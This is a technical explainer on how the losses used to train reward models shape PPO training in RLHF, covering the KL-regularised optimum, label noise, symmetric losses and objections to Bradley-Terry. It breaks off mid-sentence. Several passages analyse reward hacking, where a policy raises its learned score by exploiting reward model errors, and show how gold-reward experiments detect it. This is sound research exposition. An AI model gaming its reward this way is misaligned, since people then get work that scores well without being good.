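# How reward model training objectives affect RLHF outcomes under PPO

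## From preference data to a policy trained with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the language model in small steps so that its responses score higher. In the systems that made RLHF well known, that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method from 2017.

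During the final stage, PPO, no one reads the responses, so human comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. How the reward model learned to assign those scores therefore matters. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead PPO to different policies, because PPO's updates depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

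### Three stages and four networks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) established the usual procedure with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), GPT-3 learned to imitate responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, PPO trained the SFT model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

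Most of the comparisons in that project were between responses from SFT models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. So during PPO, the reward model had to score responses from a policy that was moving away from the models whose responses people had judged.

The PPO stage involves four networks:

- The policy, or actor, is the language model in training. It writes the responses.
- The reference policy is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before PPO, normally the SFT model. PPO charges the policy for departing from it.
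- The reward model, also frozen by now, gives each prompt and response one score.
- The critic, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. It learns alongside the policy and is usually a full-size language model too.

PPO training needs a lot of memory. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) built an open reproduction of an early OpenAI summarisation pipeline, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest policy, they moved the reference policy and the reward model from GPU to CPU memory, on machines with eight H100s.

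### What the reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has swapped for a small linear head that produces one number. Huang and colleagues start theirs from the SFT model. The standard training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, it is one line:

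$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. The loss treats the first response's score minus the second's as the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the person prefers it, 1 means about 73%, and 2 about 88%. Alternative losses add a margin to this formula or replace the logistic curve.

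The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. Because each comparison involves a single prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore weak evidence of which prompt got the better response.

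In principle, the preference data determine the scale of the scores but not their level. Doubling every score turns a predicted 73% into 88%, which raises the loss if people agree 73% of the time. How well the data determine the scale in practice is measured by calibration, the agreement between the probabilities implied by the score gaps and the rates at which people prefer the responses.

### One round of PPO

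The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the finished responses, the reference policy computes the probability it would have given to each token of the same text, and the critic makes its prediction at each token. From these numbers the training code works out a reward for every token:

$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

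The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. It subtracts $0.69\beta$ from the reward for a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, and it adds to the reward for a token that is less likely under the policy. Summed over the response, the penalties equal $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the whole text. The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is zero except at the last token, $T$, where it equals the reward model's score.

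The code needs to read the reward model's score at the right token. Huang and colleagues use the token that marks the end of the text. In one response they print, the reward model's output is 0.65 at that token and falls as low as −7.04 earlier, and they found that outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. A response that hits the length limit has no end marker and so no meaningful score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommends penalizing such responses instead of using whatever number the reward model produces.

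The next quantity is the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better things turned out after a token than the critic had predicted (the usual recipe is generalized advantage estimation, which blends the critic's predictions with the rewards that followed). A positive advantage means the token should become more likely. PPO applies it through this objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

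The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the policy now with the policy that sampled the batch. It exists because sampling is slow, and developers like to take several gradient steps, commonly one to four, on the same responses. At the first step the ratio is exactly 1. (Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because with dropout on the ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had learned anything.)

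Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective increases with its probability up to 0.12 and is flat above that, so the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. In all other cases, PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, including to reverse an earlier step that moved the probability in the wrong direction. Meanwhile, the critic trains on the observed returns. The policy then samples new responses and the process repeats.

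PPO therefore restrains the policy in two ways that are easy to confuse. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that sampled the current batch, but that sampling policy is replaced every round, so small steps can add up to almost any distance over a few hundred rounds. Only the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from where it started. Where a long run ends up depends mostly on the reward model's scores and $\beta$.

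### The policy that PPO is aiming for

Leave the algorithm aside for a moment and ask which policy would be best, for one prompt, if training could reach any policy at all. The objective is the expected score minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the solution in closed form:

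$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its score over $\beta$; $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Put that expression into the objective and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

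$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer.

Adding a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt multiplies every product, and therefore $Z$, by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. The level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss left open, thus has no effect on the optimum. Doubling every score changes the exponent to $2r/\beta$, which equals $r/(\beta/2)$, so it gives the same optimum as halving $\beta$. The optimum depends on the scores and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so a value of $\beta$ from another run can't be interpreted without the scale of that run's reward model.

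Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The products are $0.6 \times 1 = 0.60$, $0.3 \times 2.72 = 0.82$ and $0.1 \times 7.39 = 0.74$. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column below.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with scores doubled, or β = 0.5 |
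|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With the original scores, the optimal policy spreads its probability fairly evenly, and B is the most likely response because its higher probability under the reference policy outweighs C's higher score. Doubling the scores gives C two thirds of the probability and raises the KL divergence from the reference policy from about 0.30 to 1.06. It doesn't change the ranking of the three responses, so it wouldn't change the reward model's accuracy on a test of which of two responses scores higher. The second policy is better if C deserves its score, but if that score is a mistake, doubling the scores nearly doubles how often the policy produces C in error.

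For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the same formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

If the reward model is well calibrated, $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ is the odds that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by these human odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 60% of people prefer $a$, the human odds are 1.5, so the policy multiplies the reference odds by 1.5 when $\beta = 1$ and by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, when $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response, the second case turns a 60% preference into a 98% chance of choosing $a$ over $b$. The score gap in this example is only about 0.4, and a reward model error of that size would have the same effect.

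A real run only approximates this optimum, and the two properties hold less exactly during training. A constant added to the scores cancels only once the critic has learned to predict it, and only if it is added for every response. If truncated responses get a fixed penalty instead of a score, raising all the other scores by 5 makes truncation 5 points worse by comparison. Doubling both the scores and $\beta$ leaves the optimum unchanged, but the critic then has to fit targets twice as large, and the size of the policy's steps depends on whether the code normalises the advantages.

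### Why experiments use a gold reward

Testing whether one reward model trains a better policy than another requires a measure other than the reward models, because a policy can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the reward model it was trained on. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to compare outputs, and Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare their models' summaries with human-written ones. Both methods work for a handful of finished models, but an experiment that compares five losses at four values of $\beta$ with three random seeds has 60 runs. Saving 20 checkpoints from each run gives 1,200 policies, which would need 600,000 judgements at 500 comparisons per policy.

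Experimenters often replace human annotators with a gold reward model, a stronger model whose scores they treat as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses. Experimenters train a second reward model, which is smaller or has less data, on those labels, and then use PPO to train a policy against it. They score the policy's responses with both models. While both scores rise, the policy is improving by the experiment's standard. When the second model's score keeps rising but the gold score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the second model. Scoring another checkpoint takes almost no effort, and experimenters can add a known amount of noise to the labels to imitate careless annotators.

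Results obtained with a gold model measure agreement with another network, which has faults of its own. If the gold model shares a base model or training data with the reward model under test, the two may well share errors that the experiment cannot detect. Gold labels are also an easier test of a loss than human labels, because a gold model gives each response one number. Its preferences are therefore always consistent, and another scalar reward model can in principle match them perfectly. Liu and colleagues review evidence that human annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, which breaks the assumption that a single set of scores lies behind all the labels.

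### Where PPO stands in 2026

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls PPO the principal algorithm for RLHF, which is a fair description of textbooks and the research literature, but most published recipes for large models have moved to other methods. In the year-by-year *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the last recipe listed with PPO is Llama 2, from July 2023, which used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta kept a reward model but used it only to filter responses, and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the closed-form optimum so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward score, then fits the policy directly to the preference pairs without sampling responses.

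The larger shift came with reasoning models. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so no reward model is necessary. DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made this kind of training central and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, which removes the critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory. The choice of algorithm is separate from the source of the reward, since PPO and GRPO each work with learned or program-checked rewards. Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that learned rewards remain mainly a tool for chat models, since helpfulness and tone have no correct answer to check against.

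New work still uses PPO with a learned reward, often as a baseline. For example, *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) used PPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against a 32-billion-parameter reward model with outputs mapped to between 0 and 1. PPO raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts, from 2.8% to 7.5%, and the mean score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 4.66 to 6.35 out of 10. The paper's own method reached 8.1% and 6.91. A separate language model judged the responses on both benchmarks.

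Interest in critics is also returning, for reasons mostly unrelated to human preferences. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better with small batches. On mathematics problems, GRPO matched PPO at 256 responses per batch when PPO relied only lightly on its critic, and outperformed it at about 1,000 when PPO relied on the critic heavily. These results help assess whether a critic is worth using, but they don't directly test learned rewards, because every language-model run used automatically checked rewards. Both methods also replaced PPO's clipping with a mask that drops tokens whose probability has shifted too far.

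The KL penalty is also becoming less common. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) reviews the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and finds that 4 had removed it. TRL, a widely used training library, sets the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to zero by default. With $\beta$ at zero, the closed-form optimum no longer applies, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. That may be tolerable when a program has checked the answer, but with a learned reward it pushes the policy toward the reward model's largest errors, and only clipping and early stopping limit this. This setting is therefore the first to check when adapting a reasoning setup for RLHF.

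The algorithms also differ in how they treat the scale of the scores, so findings do not always carry over. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before it computes advantages, which is why doubling the scores acts like halving $\beta$. The same holds for REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler method without a critic that compares each response with the average of the others. Standard GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, then adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. Doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation, so the update is unchanged. An experiment on reward scale that uses standard GRPO can therefore show no effect even if the same reward models would have produced one under PPO.

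## Choosing the pairwise preference loss

PPO is sensitive to the size of the reward model's scores, which depends largely on the loss used to train the reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss is the usual choice, but any binary classification loss can replace it. The common losses target the same ranking of two responses but different gaps between their scores, so the policy that PPO optimizes toward also differs.

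### Four losses for one score gap

For two responses to the same prompt, the score gap $z$ is the first response's score minus the second's. An annotator's choice between them is a binary label, so a reward model that predicts the label from the sign of $z$ is a binary classifier. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it can only output differences between two scores. Liu and colleagues point out that if only the final linear layer is trained, Bradley-Terry training is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

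The table gives four losses for a pair where the annotator chose the first response. If the annotator chose the second, $-z$ replaces $z$.

| Loss | Formula | Slope | Slope at z = −5 | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | $-1/(1+e^{z})$ | −0.993 | −0.5 | −0.007 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | −1 below z = 1, 0 above | −1 | −1 | 0 |
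| Squared | $(1-z)^2$ | $-2(1-z)$ | −12 | −2 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{z})$ | $-e^{z}/(1+e^{z})^2$ | −0.007 | −0.25 | −0.007 |

The gradient for the reward model's parameters is this slope times $(\nabla r(x,y_c) - \nabla r(x,y_r))$. When the slope is negative, training pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and a steeper slope makes that push stronger.

At a gap of −5, the reward model scores the rejected response 5 points above the chosen one, so either the model or the label is wrong. The logistic and hinge losses have gradients at or near their maximum size here, and the squared loss has a gradient about 12 times as large. The sigmoid loss has a gradient close to zero, so the pair has almost no effect on training. At a gap of 5, the model already ranks the pair as the annotator did, but the squared loss pulls the gap down towards 1.

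### The gap that minimises each loss

Annotators often disagree. If a share $p$ of them prefers the first response, the average loss is

$$C(z) = p\,\ell(z) + (1-p)\,\ell(-z).$$

We assume for now that training can set this gap freely. For the logistic loss, the slope of $C$ is zero at $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the best gap is the log-odds. For the squared loss, the best gap is $2p-1$.

If a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response, the average hinge loss at reward gap $z$ is $1-(2p-1)z$ for $z$ between −1 and 1. When $p$ is above one half, the loss falls until the gap reaches 1 and then rises. The best gap is therefore exactly 1, whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer the first response. The average sigmoid loss is $p-(2p-1)\sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and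 Sugiyama, 2019) lists the same minimisers for ordinary classification, except that it gives ±1 for the sigmoid loss. That answer is unique only if outputs stay between −1 and 1.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $e^{z/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the four losses give these results:

| Loss | Gap at p = 0.8 | Odds multiplied by | Gap at p = 0.55 | Odds multiplied by |
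|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 1,024 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| Hinge | 1 | 148 | 1 | 148 |
| Squared | 0.6 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

All four losses put the first response ahead in both cases, so a test of ranking accuracy would give them the same mark.

Some of the differences are only in scale, and changing $\beta$ can offset them. Near an even split, the log-odds are about twice $2p-1$, so squared-loss scores with $\beta = 0.1$ multiply the odds by 2.7 at $p = 0.55$, as do logistic scores with $\beta = 0.2$. At $p = 0.8$, the squared-loss scores multiply the odds by only 403, compared with 1,024 for the logistic scores, because the best squared-loss gap for a pair never exceeds 1.

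The hinge loss gives a 55% preference the same reward gap as an 80% preference, and no value of $\beta$ can correct this. The policy then follows either weak preferences too closely or strong ones too loosely. Under the sigmoid loss, the gap mostly depends on how long training ran and whether the code limits the scores.

### When each pair has only one label

When every annotator prefers the same response, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, and so is the ideal reward gap under the logistic loss (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*). In most preference datasets, every pair looks unanimous because one person judged it once.

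The Bradley-Terry model comes from settings with far more comparisons per item than reward modelling has. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with the public contests that rank chatbots. In those contests, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison.

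If the reward model is flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly, it can make every gap $z$ positive, and scaling up all the scores then always lowers the loss. The loss has no minimum, so the scores keep growing as long as training continues, though ever more slowly because the slope shrinks roughly as $e^{-z}$. A pair on which 80% of people would agree can end up with a gap of 5, which implies 99.3% agreement.

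Similarity between pairs limits this growth. If a reward model can't tell ten pairs apart, and annotators chose the more detailed response in eight of them, the model has to give all ten the same score gap between the more detailed response and the other. The gap that minimises the loss is ln 4. Once the model can memorise each pair, it no longer has to average over them. Logistic scores therefore approximate log-odds only if training stops before the model memorises the pairs, or if something else limits the scores. For example, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss (separate from PPO's KL penalty), which makes the loss-minimising gap finite.

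The squared loss has a finite target even for a single label. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss. In a small synthetic experiment, DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO could avoid. However, a reward model that memorises its labels under the squared loss gives every training pair a gap of 1, regardless of how strong the preference is.

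### Flipped labels

Annotators label some pairs by mistake. If they flip a random share $\varepsilon = 0.2$ of their labels, an 80% preference appears as 68% in the data, and the reward gap that minimizes the logistic loss falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences, falling from 4.60 to 1.35 for a 99% preference but only from 0.20 to 0.12 for a 55% preference. Smaller gaps affect PPO much as a larger $\beta$ would.

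The sigmoid loss belongs to a family that resists such flips. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$, which is 1 for the sigmoid loss. Averaging over the flips gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, label noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With enough data, the reward model that does better on clean labels therefore also does better on noisy ones. However, Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that a symmetric loss can't recover $p$, and that it can't be convex if it is never negative. A reward model that starts out badly wrong about a pair may therefore get almost no gradient to correct it, even when the label is right.

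Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reward modelling in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They first trained small networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, using the digit as the true reward and drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Accuracy was how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score. With no extra label flips, accuracy was 89.8% for the logistic loss, 91.2% for the sigmoid loss and 92.2% for the ramp loss, a symmetric loss made of straight lines. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy fell to 58.3%, 68.8% and 70.8%, respectively.

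The logistic loss did worse here probably because the data were limited. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, the logistic loss ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates. Random flips pull every win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, so they don't change that ranking. But these networks trained for 100 epochs on a fixed set of pairs, and the logistic loss has the largest gradients on labels that contradict the model's scores, so the networks likely did worse because they memorised flipped labels.

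Nishimori and colleagues also prove that lopsided errors are equivalent to symmetric ones, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. The equivalence holds for an annotator who favours whichever response comes first, provided the order is random, but not for one who favours a particular model's responses, although the paper uses that as an example. Suppose 30% of people prefer GPT-4's response to a prompt, and annotators wrongly switch to GPT-4 in 40% of the remaining cases. Then 58% of the labels favour GPT-4 ($0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.40$). This reverses the majority, and no loss can detect the reversal from the labels alone. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors are unrelated to the content of the pair, and that real annotators make more mistakes when responses are similar.

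Their language model experiments used offline optimisation, not PPO. They put the symmetric losses into DPO's objective and trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs, with no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference responses, and the win rates were as follows:

| Dataset and loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
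| Anthropic HH, sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, logistic (DPO) | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss performed best throughout, but the logistic loss's score fell by only about five points when 40% of labels were wrong, far less than in the digit experiment.

Sun and colleagues tested another alternative to Bradley-Terry with more realistic label noise, where close pairs had more errors. They trained a classifier to predict from a response alone whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's output as the score. Gold reward models supplied the labels. The classifiers' performance declined less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. The experiment used best-of-N sampling, which generates many responses (here 500) and keeps the one with the highest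 score, so it didn't test PPO either.

A symmetric loss is thus worth trying for PPO when a large share of the labels is wrong, but these experiments don't show how its scores behave under a KL penalty. Random disagreement is also useful, because under the Bradley-Terry model annotators split more evenly on responses that are closer in quality. A reward model trained with the logistic loss learns the size of the gap from that split.

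### What a correct ranking guarantees

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing function of the true reward has the same best response. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, but PPO with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, so it needs a separate argument, which Nishimori and colleagues provide. They call a reward model rank-preserving if it scores one response above another whenever the true reward does. They prove that the optimal policy for any such reward model has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy.

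A short proof uses covariance. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a weight, $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. These weights average 1 under the reference policy, so if $R$ is the true reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w, R).$$

If the reward model is rank-preserving, responses with a higher true reward get a larger weight, so the covariance is positive. The proof requires only that the true reward varies across responses and that the reference policy can produce every response.

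The theorem does not specify the size of the improvement. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give a good response, with a true reward of 1, or a bad one, with a true reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, a rank-preserving reward model raises the expected true reward from 0.5 to 0.5025 if it scores the good response 0.01 higher than the bad one, and to 0.993 if it scores the good response 5 higher.

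The same reasoning shows that reward hacking requires mistakes in the ranking. As $1/\beta$ increases, the optimal policy's expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $r$ and $R$ under that policy. This covariance can't be negative if $r$ preserves the ranking, so weakening the KL penalty would never lower the optimal policy's expected true reward. When quality falls as PPO raises the score, either the policy is far from the optimum or the reward model misranks responses that the policy now produces.

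Misranking is hard to avoid because the theorem guarantees a rank-preserving reward model only when every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data and training finds the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited labels. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ responses of 20 tokens. A single scoring error can spoil the optimal policy. If the reference policy gives a bad response 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.2$ gives it 96% of the time.

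Another problem is that a classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose best gap for a single pair has the correct sign, may not rank several responses correctly. Nishimori and colleagues state that any such loss gives the correct ranking, and all four losses above qualify. But the gaps between three responses have to add up, and the best gaps for separate pairs may not. For example, the hinge loss favours a gap of 1 for every pair, yet if A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, A must score 2 more than C. In *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, Gao and Zhou (2012) studied a related task, ranking positive examples above negative ones. They proved that the hinge loss can fail to produce the right ranking in that task even with unlimited data, whereas the logistic loss succeeds.

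Training a reward model with hinge loss can erase a preference present in the data. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 79% prefer A to C, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. If every pair is equally common in the data, the total hinge loss is lowest when A and B both score 1 and C scores 0, so the preference for A over B disappears.

The logistic loss can fail when preferences don't fit the model. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C. But B has a higher average win rate than A, 70% against 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. The logistic loss is lowest when B scores about 0.31 more than A, which is the wrong order by the theorem's definition.

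The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid both failures because they never penalise a gap for being too large. Placing A, B and C far apart in the right order therefore works for every pair at once. The guarantee holds for both losses, which Nishimori and colleagues use in their language model experiments, as long as majority preferences are consistent. It also holds for the logistic loss if preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

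It does not hold for every symmetric loss. The "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, is lowest when every response that wins more than half its comparisons gets the maximum score and every other response gets the minimum. In the digit experiment, which limited scores to between −20 and 20, the digits 5 to 9 would all score 20 and the digits 0 to 4 would all score −20. If pairs within each half were then ordered at random, accuracy would be 78%, which is close to the measured 77.7%.

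### Objections to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve is itself an assumption. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to a response's true value, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. The choice makes little difference for moderate preferences. The value gap at an 80% preference rate is 6.7 times the gap at 55% under Thurstone's model and 6.9 times under Bradley-Terry, and adjusting $\beta$ can compensate for the remaining difference.

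A more serious objection is that preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the last third C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Minimizing the logistic loss then gives all three responses the same score.

Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without being cyclic. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, the order is clear, but Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two figures imply 69% for the third. Wills and colleagues analyse this mismatch for DPO, which uses the same loss. They measure it by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero for every triangle exactly when Bradley-Terry holds. They also show that a larger network can't remove the resulting error.

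The damage is small in mild cases. For the three 60% preferences, the best logistic fit predicts 57%, 57% and 63%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the loss always gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences in KL divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so changing which responses annotators compare can change the scores even if nobody's preferences change.

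Pukdee and colleagues also show that the data fit Bradley-Terry if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two sources. Developers can arrange this by using a "good" and a "bad" generator. The ideal score is then the log of how many times more likely the good generator is than the bad one to write the response. This score measures quality only to the extent that the generators differ in quality and nothing else.

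Bradley-Terry has no outcome for when an annotator finds two responses equally good or can't compare them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds both outcomes to the model and recovers Bradley-Terry when their probabilities are zero. A common workaround is to count a tie as half a vote for each response. The logistic and squared losses then sensibly pull the reward gap towards 0, while the average hinge loss is flat between −1 and 1. For a symmetric loss, the losses from the two half votes add up to the same constant at any gap, so the reward model learns nothing from ties.

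Even with half votes, a response that everyone likes equally well looks the same as one that half the annotators love and half hate. This is part of a wider objection that Bradley-Terry treats annotators with different values as noisy observers of a single truth. Halpern and colleagues explain that ranking by average win rate favours responses most people find acceptable over those with strong support and strong opposition. In the example with A, B and C, that meant choosing B, although 60% of annotators preferred A. Someone who wants a broadly acceptable assistant may see this as a strength.

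The dependence on the other candidates is harder to defend. Without C in the data, A would have scored 0.41 more than B. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and each copy adds weight to comparisons with that answer. As a remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the loss that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. Its results depend on how similarity is measured.

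They also report a failure that comes from sharing parameters across responses. For reward models that are linear in fixed features, there are populations in which every annotator prefers one response but the trained model scores the other higher. The proof covers the logistic, hinge and squared losses, so switching among them doesn't solve the problem.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The logistic loss then ranks responses by how many pairs they win, which would put A first in the example. This makes the reward model's ranking better reflect the majority's, but it loses the strength of each preference, because every pair becomes unanimous and the logistic loss pushes the reward gaps towards infinity.

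Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a model of pairwise preferences, and searches for a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. When preferences are circular, that policy chooses randomly among several responses. PPO could still perform the updates, but a response's reward would depend on the opposing policy's responses, which change during training.

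## Training on how strong a preference is

A binary label records which response an annotator preferred but not by how much. From such labels alone, a reward model can learn the strength of a preference only by generalising from one comparison to another, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. Developers can also ask annotators to choose between options such as "slightly better" and "much better", rate each response on its own, or say which of two preferences is stronger. Each kind of answer requires a different loss, and these losses have quite different effects on the score gap that PPO later acts on.

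### Margins and weights

When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, it subtracted a margin inside the logistic loss, based on how strongly annotators had preferred the winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this loss with one of their own, scaled Bradley-Terry, which moves the same number outside the logarithm:

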